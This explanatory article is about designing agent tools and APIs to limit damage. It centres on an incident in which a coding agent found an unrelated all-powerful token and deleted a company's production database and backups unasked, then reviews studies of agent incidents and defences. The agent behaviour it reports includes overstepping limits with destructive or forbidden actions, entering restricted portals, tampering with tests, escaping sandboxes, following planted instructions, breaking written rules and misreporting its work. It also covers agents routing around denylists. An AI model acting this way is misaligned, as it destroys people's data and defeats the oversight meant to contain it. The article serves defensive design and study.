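# Tool and API designs that make it easy for AI agents to do damage, and how to fix them

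## How AI agents act through tools, and how one deleted a company's database

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any function that the program lets the model use, such as reading a file, searching the web, sending an email, running a command or deleting a record. Programmers now give agents a good deal of ordinary software work, much of it close to the systems where businesses keep their data. Agents make mistakes there, as people do. The damage depends heavily on the design of the tools and the services behind them, so the same wrong guess can produce an error message in one system and empty the database in another.

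### From a line of text to a deleted record

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so a surrounding program runs the tools. Each turn, the program gives the model the user's request, the history so far and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The model writes back the name of a tool and a value for each argument, such as `delete_file` and `report_old.txt`. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the history and passes everything to the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. A long task can take dozens of turns, and nobody has to look at any of them unless the program stops to ask for approval.

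Many tools act on services outside the user's computer. To use one, the program sends a request to the service's API, the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. It attaches a credential, which is a secret, such as a password or a token (a long string of random characters), that proves who sent the request. The service looks up the account that the credential belongs to and carries out the request if that account has permission. It can't check the intention behind the request, because the request doesn't include that information, so a deletion that an engineer planned for a week looks the same as one that a model chose by mistake.

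In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the cloud hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab describes how Railway's API works: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". A mutation is a request that changes something. Scripts that test and release software unattended rely on this behaviour, and the API responds the same way when an agent sends the same request.

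Some services describe their operations to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model. Coding agents usually also have a much broader tool, a command line, which lets the model run any command the computer will accept. The agent can then send a request to any API whose address it knows and whose credential it can find, even if nobody meant to offer that API as a tool.

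An *affordance* is something an interface makes possible or easy. The trash can on a desktop lets users recover a deleted file, while the Unix command `rm` removes the file outright. An *environment* is a separate copy of a system. For example, a car rental firm takes real bookings in its production environment, while its programmers test a new payment page with invented customers in staging. A *credential*, such as the token a release script sends with each request, has a *scope*, which is the set of operations, resources and environments it is valid for. A token with a narrow scope might only allow reading the logs of one project in staging.

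The *identity* is the account under which a service carries out a request. If a programmer pastes her own token into a script, the service treats the script's requests as hers. A company can instead give the script its own account. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by AI systems, calls such an account a non-human identity. *Least privilege* is the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. For example, a script that adds up monthly sales may read the sales table but not change it. The *blast radius* is everything that one identity, credential or request can damage. A backup on the same disk as the original is within the blast radius of a command that wipes the disk.

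### Friday 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its production database ran on Railway and stored its data on a volume, a kind of virtual disk. The company programmed in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic.

PocketOS and Railway each published an account of the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted his, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X on Saturday 25 April, the day after the deletion. Abdelwahab published Railway's the following Tuesday. Most press reports retold Crane's account, some of them with the wrong date. Crane writes that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the date as 24 April. However, Leib's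 ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), gives Sunday as the day after the incident, and the entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), carries the date 27 April.

Crane is the only source for how the incident began. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't describe the mismatch further, but the term usually means that a program holds one secret and the service it connects to expects another, and the usual fix is to correct one of the two. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains,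 the web addresses customers use to reach a site. He writes that nothing in Railway's token creation process warned him that the token could also delete production volumes.

Railway's account overlaps with his from this point. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account, and used it to call `volumeDelete` on a production volume. Both accounts reproduce the command, a single web request containing the address of Railway's API, the token, and an instruction to delete the volume whose ID begins with 3d2c42fb. The request doesn't include the word "production" or any name that a person would recognise. Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately. Railway's web dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same action, but the agent had used an older API route that lacked the delay.

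Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, a figure that appeared in many headlines. He doesn't say what he timed, but the exact time matters little because nobody could have cancelled the request once the API had accepted it.

PocketOS also lost access to the volume's backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, says Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so wiping the volume wiped them too. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but that Railway also held disaster copies off site. Either way, the newest backup Crane could restore that weekend was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer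 customers were missing from the restored database but still existed in the payment system, which kept billing them.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data back within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave the same figure, counting from when the two men connected. That figure leaves out the earlier wait. Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. (His post is slightly inconsistent here, since it quotes a reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper had not responded in public.) Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, but doesn't say which copy it came from. If that is right, no data was permanently lost, and the harm was a weekend without three months of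 records and the work of covering the gap.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

The only direct account of why the agent deleted that particular volume is a text the model generated afterwards, when Crane asked it to explain itself. According to that text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether several environments shared the volume's ID. The widespread story that the agent thought it was deleting a staging volume has no other source.

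The text is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, although Crane calls it a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony. A model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation from the conversation. It has no separate log of what produced the action, and the question already implies that it did something wrong. Futurism's *Claude AI Deletes Company Database* warned that Crane's narrative is not wholly reliable because it leans on this self-diagnosis. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* connected the text's grovelling tone with the obsequiousness of consumer chatbots.

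One detail of the text supports the sceptics. Among the rules the model admits to breaking, the one it quotes at length forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is the program programmers use to track versions of their code. The agent deleted the database through a request to Railway's API, which is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover the deletion. The model extended the rule by analogy afterwards, to fit the accusation. The analogy is sensible, because deleting a database is worse than overwriting some code (a point the text also makes), but it is poor evidence of what the agent was considering when it acted.

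This uncertainty matters for tool design. If the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume, an API that named the environment, in the request or in a reply before the deletion, might have been enough to stop it. If the model never considered the environment, a label might have changed nothing, and only a refusal by Railway's servers would have saved the data. The commands that the agent ran before the deletion could help to decide between these explanations, but both published accounts reproduce only the last command. Abdelwahab writes that agents often have no idea, or a wrong one, of the difference between production and staging, but this is a general observation about agents, and the post cites no log of this one.

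An earlier incident is better evidence that the interface was hazardous regardless of what the model could see. Eleven days before, on 13 April, another Railway customer had lost a production database through the same request. The customer explains in a forum post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), that two volumes were attached to one database at the same path, which kept the database from starting. The customer used `volumeDelete` to delete one of them and picked the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an agent, so a person trying to fix a conflict apparently made nearly the same mistake as the agent did later that month.

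### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Railway and Cursor, but he blames Railway more because he considers its failures architectural. A single authenticated request could delete a production volume, tokens carried far more permission than their purpose required, and backups were stored with the data. He faults Cursor for advertising protection that did not work. Its documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands that would alter or destroy production environments. He also cites a December 2025 episode in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after the user told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. Crane adds that PocketOS was paying for what he regarded as the best model on the market and had written explicit safety rules into its project configuration, so he rejects the argument that it should have used a better model.

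In a statement to ABC News, Cooper instead emphasized that a "rogue customer AI" held a token with full permissions and called an outdated endpoint. Abdelwahab conceded more, saying that a narrower kind of token existed, contrary to Crane's claim, but that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and made the broadest token the easiest to create. Railway's response also supports part of Crane's complaint. By Tuesday the company had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which suggests that it could have done so earlier without much difficulty.

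Critics on social media replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (Information Age, *Gone in 9 seconds*). Users had the same disagreement on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum opened to ask what Railway would change. One reply said that a customer who doesn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine, while another comment wished for scoped keys. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) suspects over-reliance or hubris in whoever set up Cursor, but agrees with Crane that the industry is connecting agents to production faster than it is making the connections safe. It also says that a human developer would usually meet several confirmation prompts before deleting a production database. The forum post of 13 April is evidence against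 this last point, because anyone who called Railway's API directly, human or agent, met no prompt.

Crane's "it found it" is true but a weak defence, because an agent with a command line on a programmer's computer can generally read whatever the programmer can, so leaving a token in a file there is close to handing it over. He partly admitted this in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reproduces: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer". In the same reply, he compared himself to a driver who has paid for airbags and learns in the crash that the car never had any. His position on backups is harder to defend. PocketOS had no recent copy that it could restore without Railway's help. Crane's own post gives other customers the sound advice not to rely on Railway's volume backups as the only copy of their data, but PocketOS had not done this itself. In his defence, Railway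 called the feature backups, and Crane says the sentence explaining what happened to them when someone wiped the volume was buried in the documentation.

Cursor's role is the least documented part of the incident. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane does not say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command, or whether PocketOS had switched such approvals off. This matters because a person may have approved the deletion, or one of the protections that Crane says failed may not have been active. In either case, the written rules did not stop the agent. Leung and colleagues use PocketOS to argue that an instruction is not a boundary if the agent still has the tools and credentials to carry out the forbidden action, and the case supports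 this. They also repeat a report that the agent had instructions not to touch production, but Crane's post mentions only the rule about git commands and some unspecified project rules.

Crane told ABC News a few days later that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop." The PocketOS case combined four design features that fit that description. The agent used a general channel, a command line connected to an API, where deleting a volume took no more effort than looking something up. The request didn't show which environment the volume belonged to. Crane had made the token for managing domains, but it was valid for every operation in every environment of the account. The same request that deleted the original could also delete the backups.

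## Deciding where the fix belongs: the model, the tool or the system behind it

A company that wants to prevent a repeat of the PocketOS deletion can act in four places. It can choose a better-trained model or give the current one stricter instructions. It can put a filter between the model and its tools to block dangerous calls. It can replace a broad tool, such as a command line, with a narrow one, such as a tool that only adds and removes domains. Or it can change the service by removing the token's delete permission or making deletions reversible, though it may need the service's owner to cooperate. The information available at the moment of the call differs among these places, and each fix can use only the information available where it is applied.

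### What information each layer has

The model has the most information about what the user wants, but its information about the surrounding systems comes only from its input and its training. The token that the PocketOS agent found didn't show what Railway would let its holder do, and Crane hadn't known either. Better training might make a model stop and ask in such a situation, which would help, but it can't teach the model what one particular token permits.

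The simplest filter is a denylist, which refuses any request that matches a listed text pattern. A denylist can match a command that drops a table. But nothing in a volume ID beginning with 3d2c42fb shows that the volume belongs to production, so a denylist has to block every volume deletion or let that one pass. Zhang and Jiang (2026) make the general point in *Owner-Harm*, a paper on agents that damage the organisations deploying them. A monitor of tool calls has the tool's name and arguments but not the owner's authorisation, and the same call can be routine for one owner and ruinous for another. Their own filter, which combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement, caught 64.3% of 28 test cases in which an agent destroyed its owner's data or other assets. That figure probably overstates the filter's performance, since they produced the test cases themselves after tuning it. On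 AgentDojo, another group's benchmark of attacks through planted text, the full system stopped 4 of 27.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a filter called auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks calls on the user's behalf. Anthropic's internal log of agents that took more initiative than the user intended includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the filter doesn't see the results of tool calls, so that text planted in a file or web page can't mislead it. This means it also misses useful evidence in those results, such as a configuration file that names the production server. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports fewer harmful actions under auto mode than when users approved calls by hand. The company drew the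 comparison from sessions that its own safety pipeline had flagged, and a model graded the harm, so the evidence comes from a vendor and an unusual sample. The result is plausible, though, because a person who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.

A narrow tool can run checks before it acts. A tool for deleting volumes, for example, could query Railway for the volume's environment and stop if it is production. But the tool can check only the calls made through it. The PocketOS agent wrote its own web request on a command line, so a well-designed volume tool would have made no difference.

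Every request reaches the service, and on 24 April Railway's servers had the relevant facts: which account the token belonged to, which environment the volume served, and which backups would be deleted with it. They had no information about the user's intention, so any refusal would also have stopped a customer who meant to delete the volume. A service that keeps deleted data recoverable for two days avoids this problem, because nobody has to judge at the time whether a deletion is a mistake.

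### How far to trust an incident report

Choosing a fix based on an incident requires knowing what caused it, and published reports vary in accuracy. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. The team at Texas A&M University used AI agents to compare each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. Of the 253 reports, 168 matched their sources, 76 needed a correction, 7 remained unconfirmed, and 2 conflicted with their sources.

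Most of the 76 corrections concerned a number, a date or a model's name. The wrong dates in the coverage of PocketOS are errors of this kind and wouldn't mislead anyone about the cause. Omissions do more harm. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model's version, its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request), the earlier conversation, or the tool output just before the harmful action. These details would show whether the agent had received a warning.

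One of the two contradicted reports shows how hard even a flat contradiction can be to settle. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. According to The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing about any AI involvement, then its programme director denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and later the channel announced that it had found human error at Mastiff. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly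 erased by an AI agent* adds that the director did not rule out AI entirely.

Wang and colleagues cite the case as an example of a headline blaming an agent for a mistake people made. They may be right, but TV4 kept the details of its investigation private, the newspaper's sources are anonymous, and "the human factor" could also describe a person who gave an agent too much access. The accounts agree that Mastiff's backup failed and that the raw footage survived. A system designer can use those facts whether a person or an agent did the deleting.

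### Rebuilding an incident with and without the hazard

Wang and colleagues treat a report as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, extracts from each report a task, an environment, a *hazard* (the feature of the environment that, according to the report, led to the harm), the harmful action and the resulting harm. It then builds two offline copies of the environment with invented data, identical except that one, the *matched control*, lacks the hazard. The agent gets the same task in both. For example, if the reported hazard is a test suite connected to the live database, the control connects the same tests to a temporary database.

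For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

where $h$ is the harm, $H$ the hazard and $\neg H$ its absence. The notation $do(\cdot)$ means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out, rather than comparing companies that happened to have it with companies that didn't. In words, the effect is the harm rate with the hazard minus the harm rate without it. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from OpenAI, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions. Those rates are 17.9% and 0.2%, so over all the replications the hazards added about 18 percentage points. The subtraction matters because some tasks might lead to harm whatever the environment looks like, and without a control the hazard would get the blame for that as well.

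The comparison is fair only if the two copies differ in nothing but the hazard. Before testing a model, ROGUE-AI runs a reckless scripted agent, which must cause the harm in the copy with the hazard but not in the control. Code also compares the files, tools and prompts of both copies. AI agents do most of the building, and a model from another vendor reviews their work. Code, rather than a model, then inspects the files, database rows or payments left at the end of the session to decide whether harm occurred. An agent's own report doesn't count, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

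The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on each, three times per condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. One replication was based on an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of Australian government health portals. When the browser had a saved sign-in, the models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, compared with none of the 30 control sessions.

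ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications, but that figure includes older or weaker models and modified replications, so it isn't the share of incidents that current models repeat. In the main runs, the five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications and never caused it in the other 51. The team then tried those 51 on older or weaker models, which reproduced 23. It reproduced the harm in another 16 by changing the replication, for example by allowing the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out. Of the 12 that never reproduced, seven were destructive actions or cloud operations, the type of incident closest to PocketOS, and their reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

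A successful replication shows that the blamed hazard is enough to produce the harm with the models tested. It can't show that the hazard caused the original harm, because rebuilding the incident meant filling gaps in the report. To check how much this matters, the team had a second model rebuild 11 incidents without access to the first versions. The overall rate of harm was about the same, at 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. The pooled rates are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

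### What went wrong in the reported incidents

In 199 of the incidents, Wang and colleagues could confirm the report, the agent had chosen the action that caused the harm, and replicating the incident would not require training a model. Two AI labellers sorted these incidents by root cause.

| Root cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed an instruction in a web page, email or other outside text | 82 |
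| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or sent for confirmation | 27 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | Used a tool or package that was malicious or changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 |
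| Fabrication | Stated something false that someone relied on | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Turned an error into a larger one while recovering from it | 2 |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion in a conversation | 1 |

The top row is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text where an agent will read it and the agent obeys. The table alone is a poor guide to how much effort a builder should put into stopping attackers, because it mixes real accidents with demonstrations by security researchers. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused damage in actual use, 2 were prompt injection and 62 had no attacker. The most common causes of those 72 incidents were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), and the most common harm was lost data (32).

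These counts are approximate. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause for 55. The labelling rules also reserve unchecked authority for cases that fit no other cause. PocketOS, for example, would count as a wrong target if the agent mistook the volume for staging, even though its token had far too much authority. The catalogue also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and published, so a careful theft is less likely to appear in it than a database deletion. Even so, 62 of 72 is a large majority, and a filter that searches for planted instructions would find nothing in those cases.

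### How much a better model would help

ROGUE-AI reports that differences between replications account for 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between the five models account for 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications and none did in 51, so they mostly failed in the same replications. This suggests that a company gains little by switching from one of these models to another.

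However, the five models date from about the same time, so comparing them can't measure progress over time. Older models made 23 of the reported mistakes that none of the five repeated, including a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. The team also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 replications. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, against 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set. Sonnet 5.5 had also built the replications, which makes it a somewhat unusual test subject. It missed 30 others because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, and a setup error removed 15 more. Training seems to remove some of these mistakes, but 12% is a high rate if each harmful session could mean losing a production database.

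Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, unattended through ten replications of destructive incidents. In nine of them, neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. In the tenth, both destroyed files in every session. The user's documents were in iCloud, Apple's online storage, which had left empty placeholders on the disk. The agents copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, which seemed safe because the copies had passed the check the user asked for.

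To find out why agents take such steps, the team rewound 208 harmful sessions to just before the first harmful action and had the same model choose again five times. It then repeated this with one change to the text, such as adding a warning to a tool's output or removing the part of the task that called for the step. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. In 94 of those, the task had called for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard, so clearer tasks and more informative tools could help. In 42 sessions, the agent took the step almost every time, even with the hazard stated right before it. Most of these came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (22) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (15). Better labels would not have helped in these sessions, which leaves using a different model or having something outside the model refuse the action.

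Written rules are a weak way to stop an agent from doing something. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked in separate containers, and half of them lacked a key they needed to finish their task. A rule in the prompt forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on a shared message board. The prompt also contained a sentence about scoring, which may have pushed them to finish, but agents in production face such pressure too.

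The team also took defences from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes and added them to 62 of the replications. For some of these, it wrote an adaptive variant, in which the agent could do the same harm in a way the defence might miss. The table combines the sessions of all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
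| Checks at the tool: allowlists, denylists, narrower credentials, spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Each row covers different incidents, so the rates don't rank the defences exactly, but the jump in the second row from under 4% to 28% is still informative. Wang and colleagues attribute it to checks that matched the form of an action. One check blocked the paths that a website listed as off limits, but the agent fetched the same data from an unlisted path. Checks that tested the relevant fact held up better. In another replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when code compared a fingerprint of the full description at each call.

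The second row groups denylists, which check the text of a request, with narrower credentials, which limit what the service will do for a given identity. A builder needs to know how these two fixes compare with each other and with choosing another model or database.

### The model against the database

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) separated these choices in a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses and decision rules before the main runs. They studied the database engine, the program that stores the data and executes requests on it.

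The first part used no model. Scripts applied 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or running a staging cleanup on production, to four engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The study calls its experimental conditions arms. In the default arm, the script used the identity that the engine's quickstart guide provides, usually an administrator. Another arm used a least-privilege role built from the vendor's documentation. A denylist, in a weak and a strong version, stood in front of the default identity in two further arms, and the last permission arm combined the strong denylist with the restricted role. Each mistake also ran with and without a minimum backup made with the vendor's tools. (SQLite has no user accounts, so it skipped the arms with restricted roles.)

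In the second part, six small open-weight models worked as agents on nine engines. They got no warning of the hazards in ordinary requests such as "Staging looks corrupted. Reset it completely." This part compared only two setups, the default identity and the least-privilege role, and had no prepared backup. The results for denylists and backups therefore come from scripts, which don't try a workaround when a request fails.

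Kaya and colleagues marked one in fifty production records as protected. They counted a trial as permanent loss if a protected record was missing or wrongly altered at the end and the engine's own undo features could not restore it. Under default permissions, the rate of permanent loss ranged from 0% on Apache Cassandra to 15.5% on SQLite, and from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models. The spread across engines was 1.13 times the spread across models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 2.39. Because that interval includes 1, the data show no clear difference between how much the rate varied by engine and by model. More than half of the trials with loss had lost only a backup copy. Counting only original records, the spreads are still similar, with rates from 0% to 11% across engines and from 1.5% to 8.1% across models.

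The study had also predicted that *attempted* damage would vary more between engines than between models, and by the preregistered measure it did, with a ratio of 4.1. But that measure counted every deletion or update, including those the task requested. On tasks with hazards and no requested writes or cleanups, the ratio fell to about 1. The result for permanent loss is more informative, and it shows that the model still matters when the database is a good one. Larger models were not consistently safer within the range tested. Models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters lost protected data in 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% of trials, though each ran with only one random seed.

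Models account for 2% of the variance in one study and matter as much as the engine in the other because the two studies varied different things. Wang and colleagues' replications range from crypto wallets to web browsers to code repositories. In some, every model falls into a trap, and in others, none do. Kaya and colleagues used the same tasks on every engine, so the environment could differ much less. The engine is also only part of a system's design. On some engines, the restricted role removed nearly all the loss without changing the model or engine.

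Kaya and colleagues tested no frontier models or commercial agents. They ran everything on one laptop, and on three of the nine engines, none of the main models completed even half of the simple control tasks. The confidence intervals also need care because each engine's 432 default trials came from only 36 differently worded tasks, repeated across models and random seeds, and the repeats nearly always ended the same way. No independent person checked the scoring code.

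The authors also develop LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and they disclosed that a finding that permissions work better than denylists would agree with its design. They reported that finding for only one of nine classes of mistake, and noted that it followed there from how they had defined the restricted role, so the conflict of interest doesn't seem to have biased the findings. They have released the trial records and analysis scripts so anyone can check the counts.

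## Separating reading from changing and deleting

Suppose a car rental company gives an agent a tool called `run_sql`, which runs any SQL statement on the bookings database. The agent could use it to count cancelled bookings with `SELECT count(*) FROM bookings WHERE status = 'cancelled'` or to delete them with `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE status = 'cancelled'`. The program that runs the agent treats both as calls to `run_sql` with one text argument. If a user gets tired of approving counts and tells the program to stop asking about `run_sql`, the agent can also delete bookings without approval.

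A command line has the same problem, because listing a folder and erasing it are both commands. So does an API like Railway's, which uses GraphQL, a query language in which reads and mutations normally go to the same web address in the same type of request. Many other APIs use the web's GET method for reads and its DELETE method for deletions, so a simple filter can tell them apart by method alone, while a filter in front of a GraphQL API has to interpret the text of the request.

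Developers have good reasons to offer broad tools. One tool covers every task, including those nobody foresaw, and models are already trained on SQL and shell commands. Even the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates an unrelated feature with a broad tool, `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query.

### Splitting a "run SQL" tool

The rental company's agent mostly answers questions about bookings. It sometimes corrects a booking's status and, less often, deletes test bookings. The developer could replace `run_sql` with three tools, each with its own database account.

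| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool's account may do | Worst result of one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `query_bookings` | Any SQL query | Read the booking tables | A slow query, or data shown to the wrong person |
| `set_booking_status` | One booking ID and one status from a fixed list | Read bookings and change the status column | One booking with the wrong status |
| `request_deletion` | A list of booking IDs and a reason | Add an entry to a list of deletion requests | A bad request that waits for review |

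The query tool still accepts free-form SQL, which keeps much of the flexibility that made `run_sql` attractive. Its database account has read-only permission, so the database rejects a `DELETE` however the model words it. If the tool instead used an administrator's account and checked that the text looked like a query, any `DELETE` that got past the check would run.

The update tool accepts only an ID and a status from the model, and the tool's code writes the SQL statement. An SQL update without a condition changes every row in the table, but the model can't forget the condition because it never writes one. PostgreSQL also lets an administrator restrict an account's updates to a single column, so even a bug in this tool couldn't change a price.

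The deletion tool only records a request that says what to delete and why. A person, or another program with a different account, decides whether to carry it out. The tool might return a request number for use in later calls. The MCP specification advises servers to check permission again on every call, because such a number identifies the request but doesn't prove that the caller has permission.

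Under this design, an agent with a wrong idea could still call `set_booking_status` ten thousand times, once for each booking. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, which at least slows this down. The design also makes some legitimate work awkward. One task in the database study by Kaya and colleagues was to raise prices by 10% on all orders from Turkish customers. With one-row tools, that takes a call for every order, so the developer would have to build another tool for bulk changes.

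The split also does nothing against an agent that has a command line and an administrator's password.

### Labels for tools

Once reading and deleting are separate tools, the agent's program can treat them differently if it knows which tool is which. For example, it can run reads immediately and ask the user before deleting. The server can also leave some tools out. The MCP specification allows the list of tools to depend on the credential in the request, so a server might never offer `set_booking_status` to an agent with a read-only credential.

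The server can also attach *annotations*, labels that describe how a tool behaves. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves its surroundings unchanged. For tools that do change something, `destructiveHint` indicates whether they may destroy data or only add to it. In a blog post, the protocol's maintainers describe the defaults as deliberately cautious (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no annotations, clients (the programs that run agents) should assume that it can make changes, including destructive ones.

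The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The reference page for the protocol's C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, has a stricter rule that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it can't trust. The maintainers chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

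A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely on its own labels. With servers from elsewhere, a client loses little by believing a label that warns a tool is destructive, but it takes a real risk if it skips a confirmation because a tool is labeled harmless. A mistaken label can do the same damage as a dishonest one. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which covers 2,214 servers, reports widespread mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code, including side effects that the descriptions leave out.

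A `run_sql` tool can't have a useful annotation, because one label has to cover every SQL statement it might run. The accurate label is "destructive", and a client that respects it will show a warning even before a query that only reads data, such as a count of cancelled bookings. An interest group of companies that build MCP software has on its agenda the question of whether some annotations should be determined for each call. Until the protocol supports that, a label is informative only on a tool that does one kind of operation.

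*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from the protocol's public registry and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. 72 servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so developers seem to decide once for the whole server, or never consider the question. A client that followed the cautious default would have to ask for confirmation before most calls, including harmless ones. The maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they follow this default.

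*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a larger census of 98,291 tools on remote servers. It found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of them, but most of these tools also had a label marking them as read-only, which makes `destructiveHint` meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. A single publisher with a very large number of tools skews the census.

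The 3.1% figure probably understates how many tools are destructive. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people read the code of 40 MCP projects and classed 319 of 1,519 tools, or 21%, as destructive. The samples and definitions differ, so the gap doesn't measure mislabelling, but a client that asks the user only when a tool is labelled "destructive" will miss many deletions. The server seldom makes up for this, since about nine in ten of the destructive tools in that study had no confirmation step of their own.

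### A policy that refuses the call

The maintainers recommend putting guarantees in the authorization layer, the network or the runtime. *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes one way to do this for Google Cloud's own MCP servers, using a deny policy that overrides an account's other permissions. The policy blocks all accounts from calling any tool that isn't labelled read-only. It treats unlabelled tools as able to write, so a forgotten label leads to a refused call rather than an unnoticed deletion. An administrator can apply it to one project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation.

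This policy still relies on annotations, but Google writes the labels and enforces the rule, so it doesn't require trusting labels from an unknown third party. Google refuses the call after the model has chosen the tool, so the model's opinion of the tool doesn't affect the refusal.

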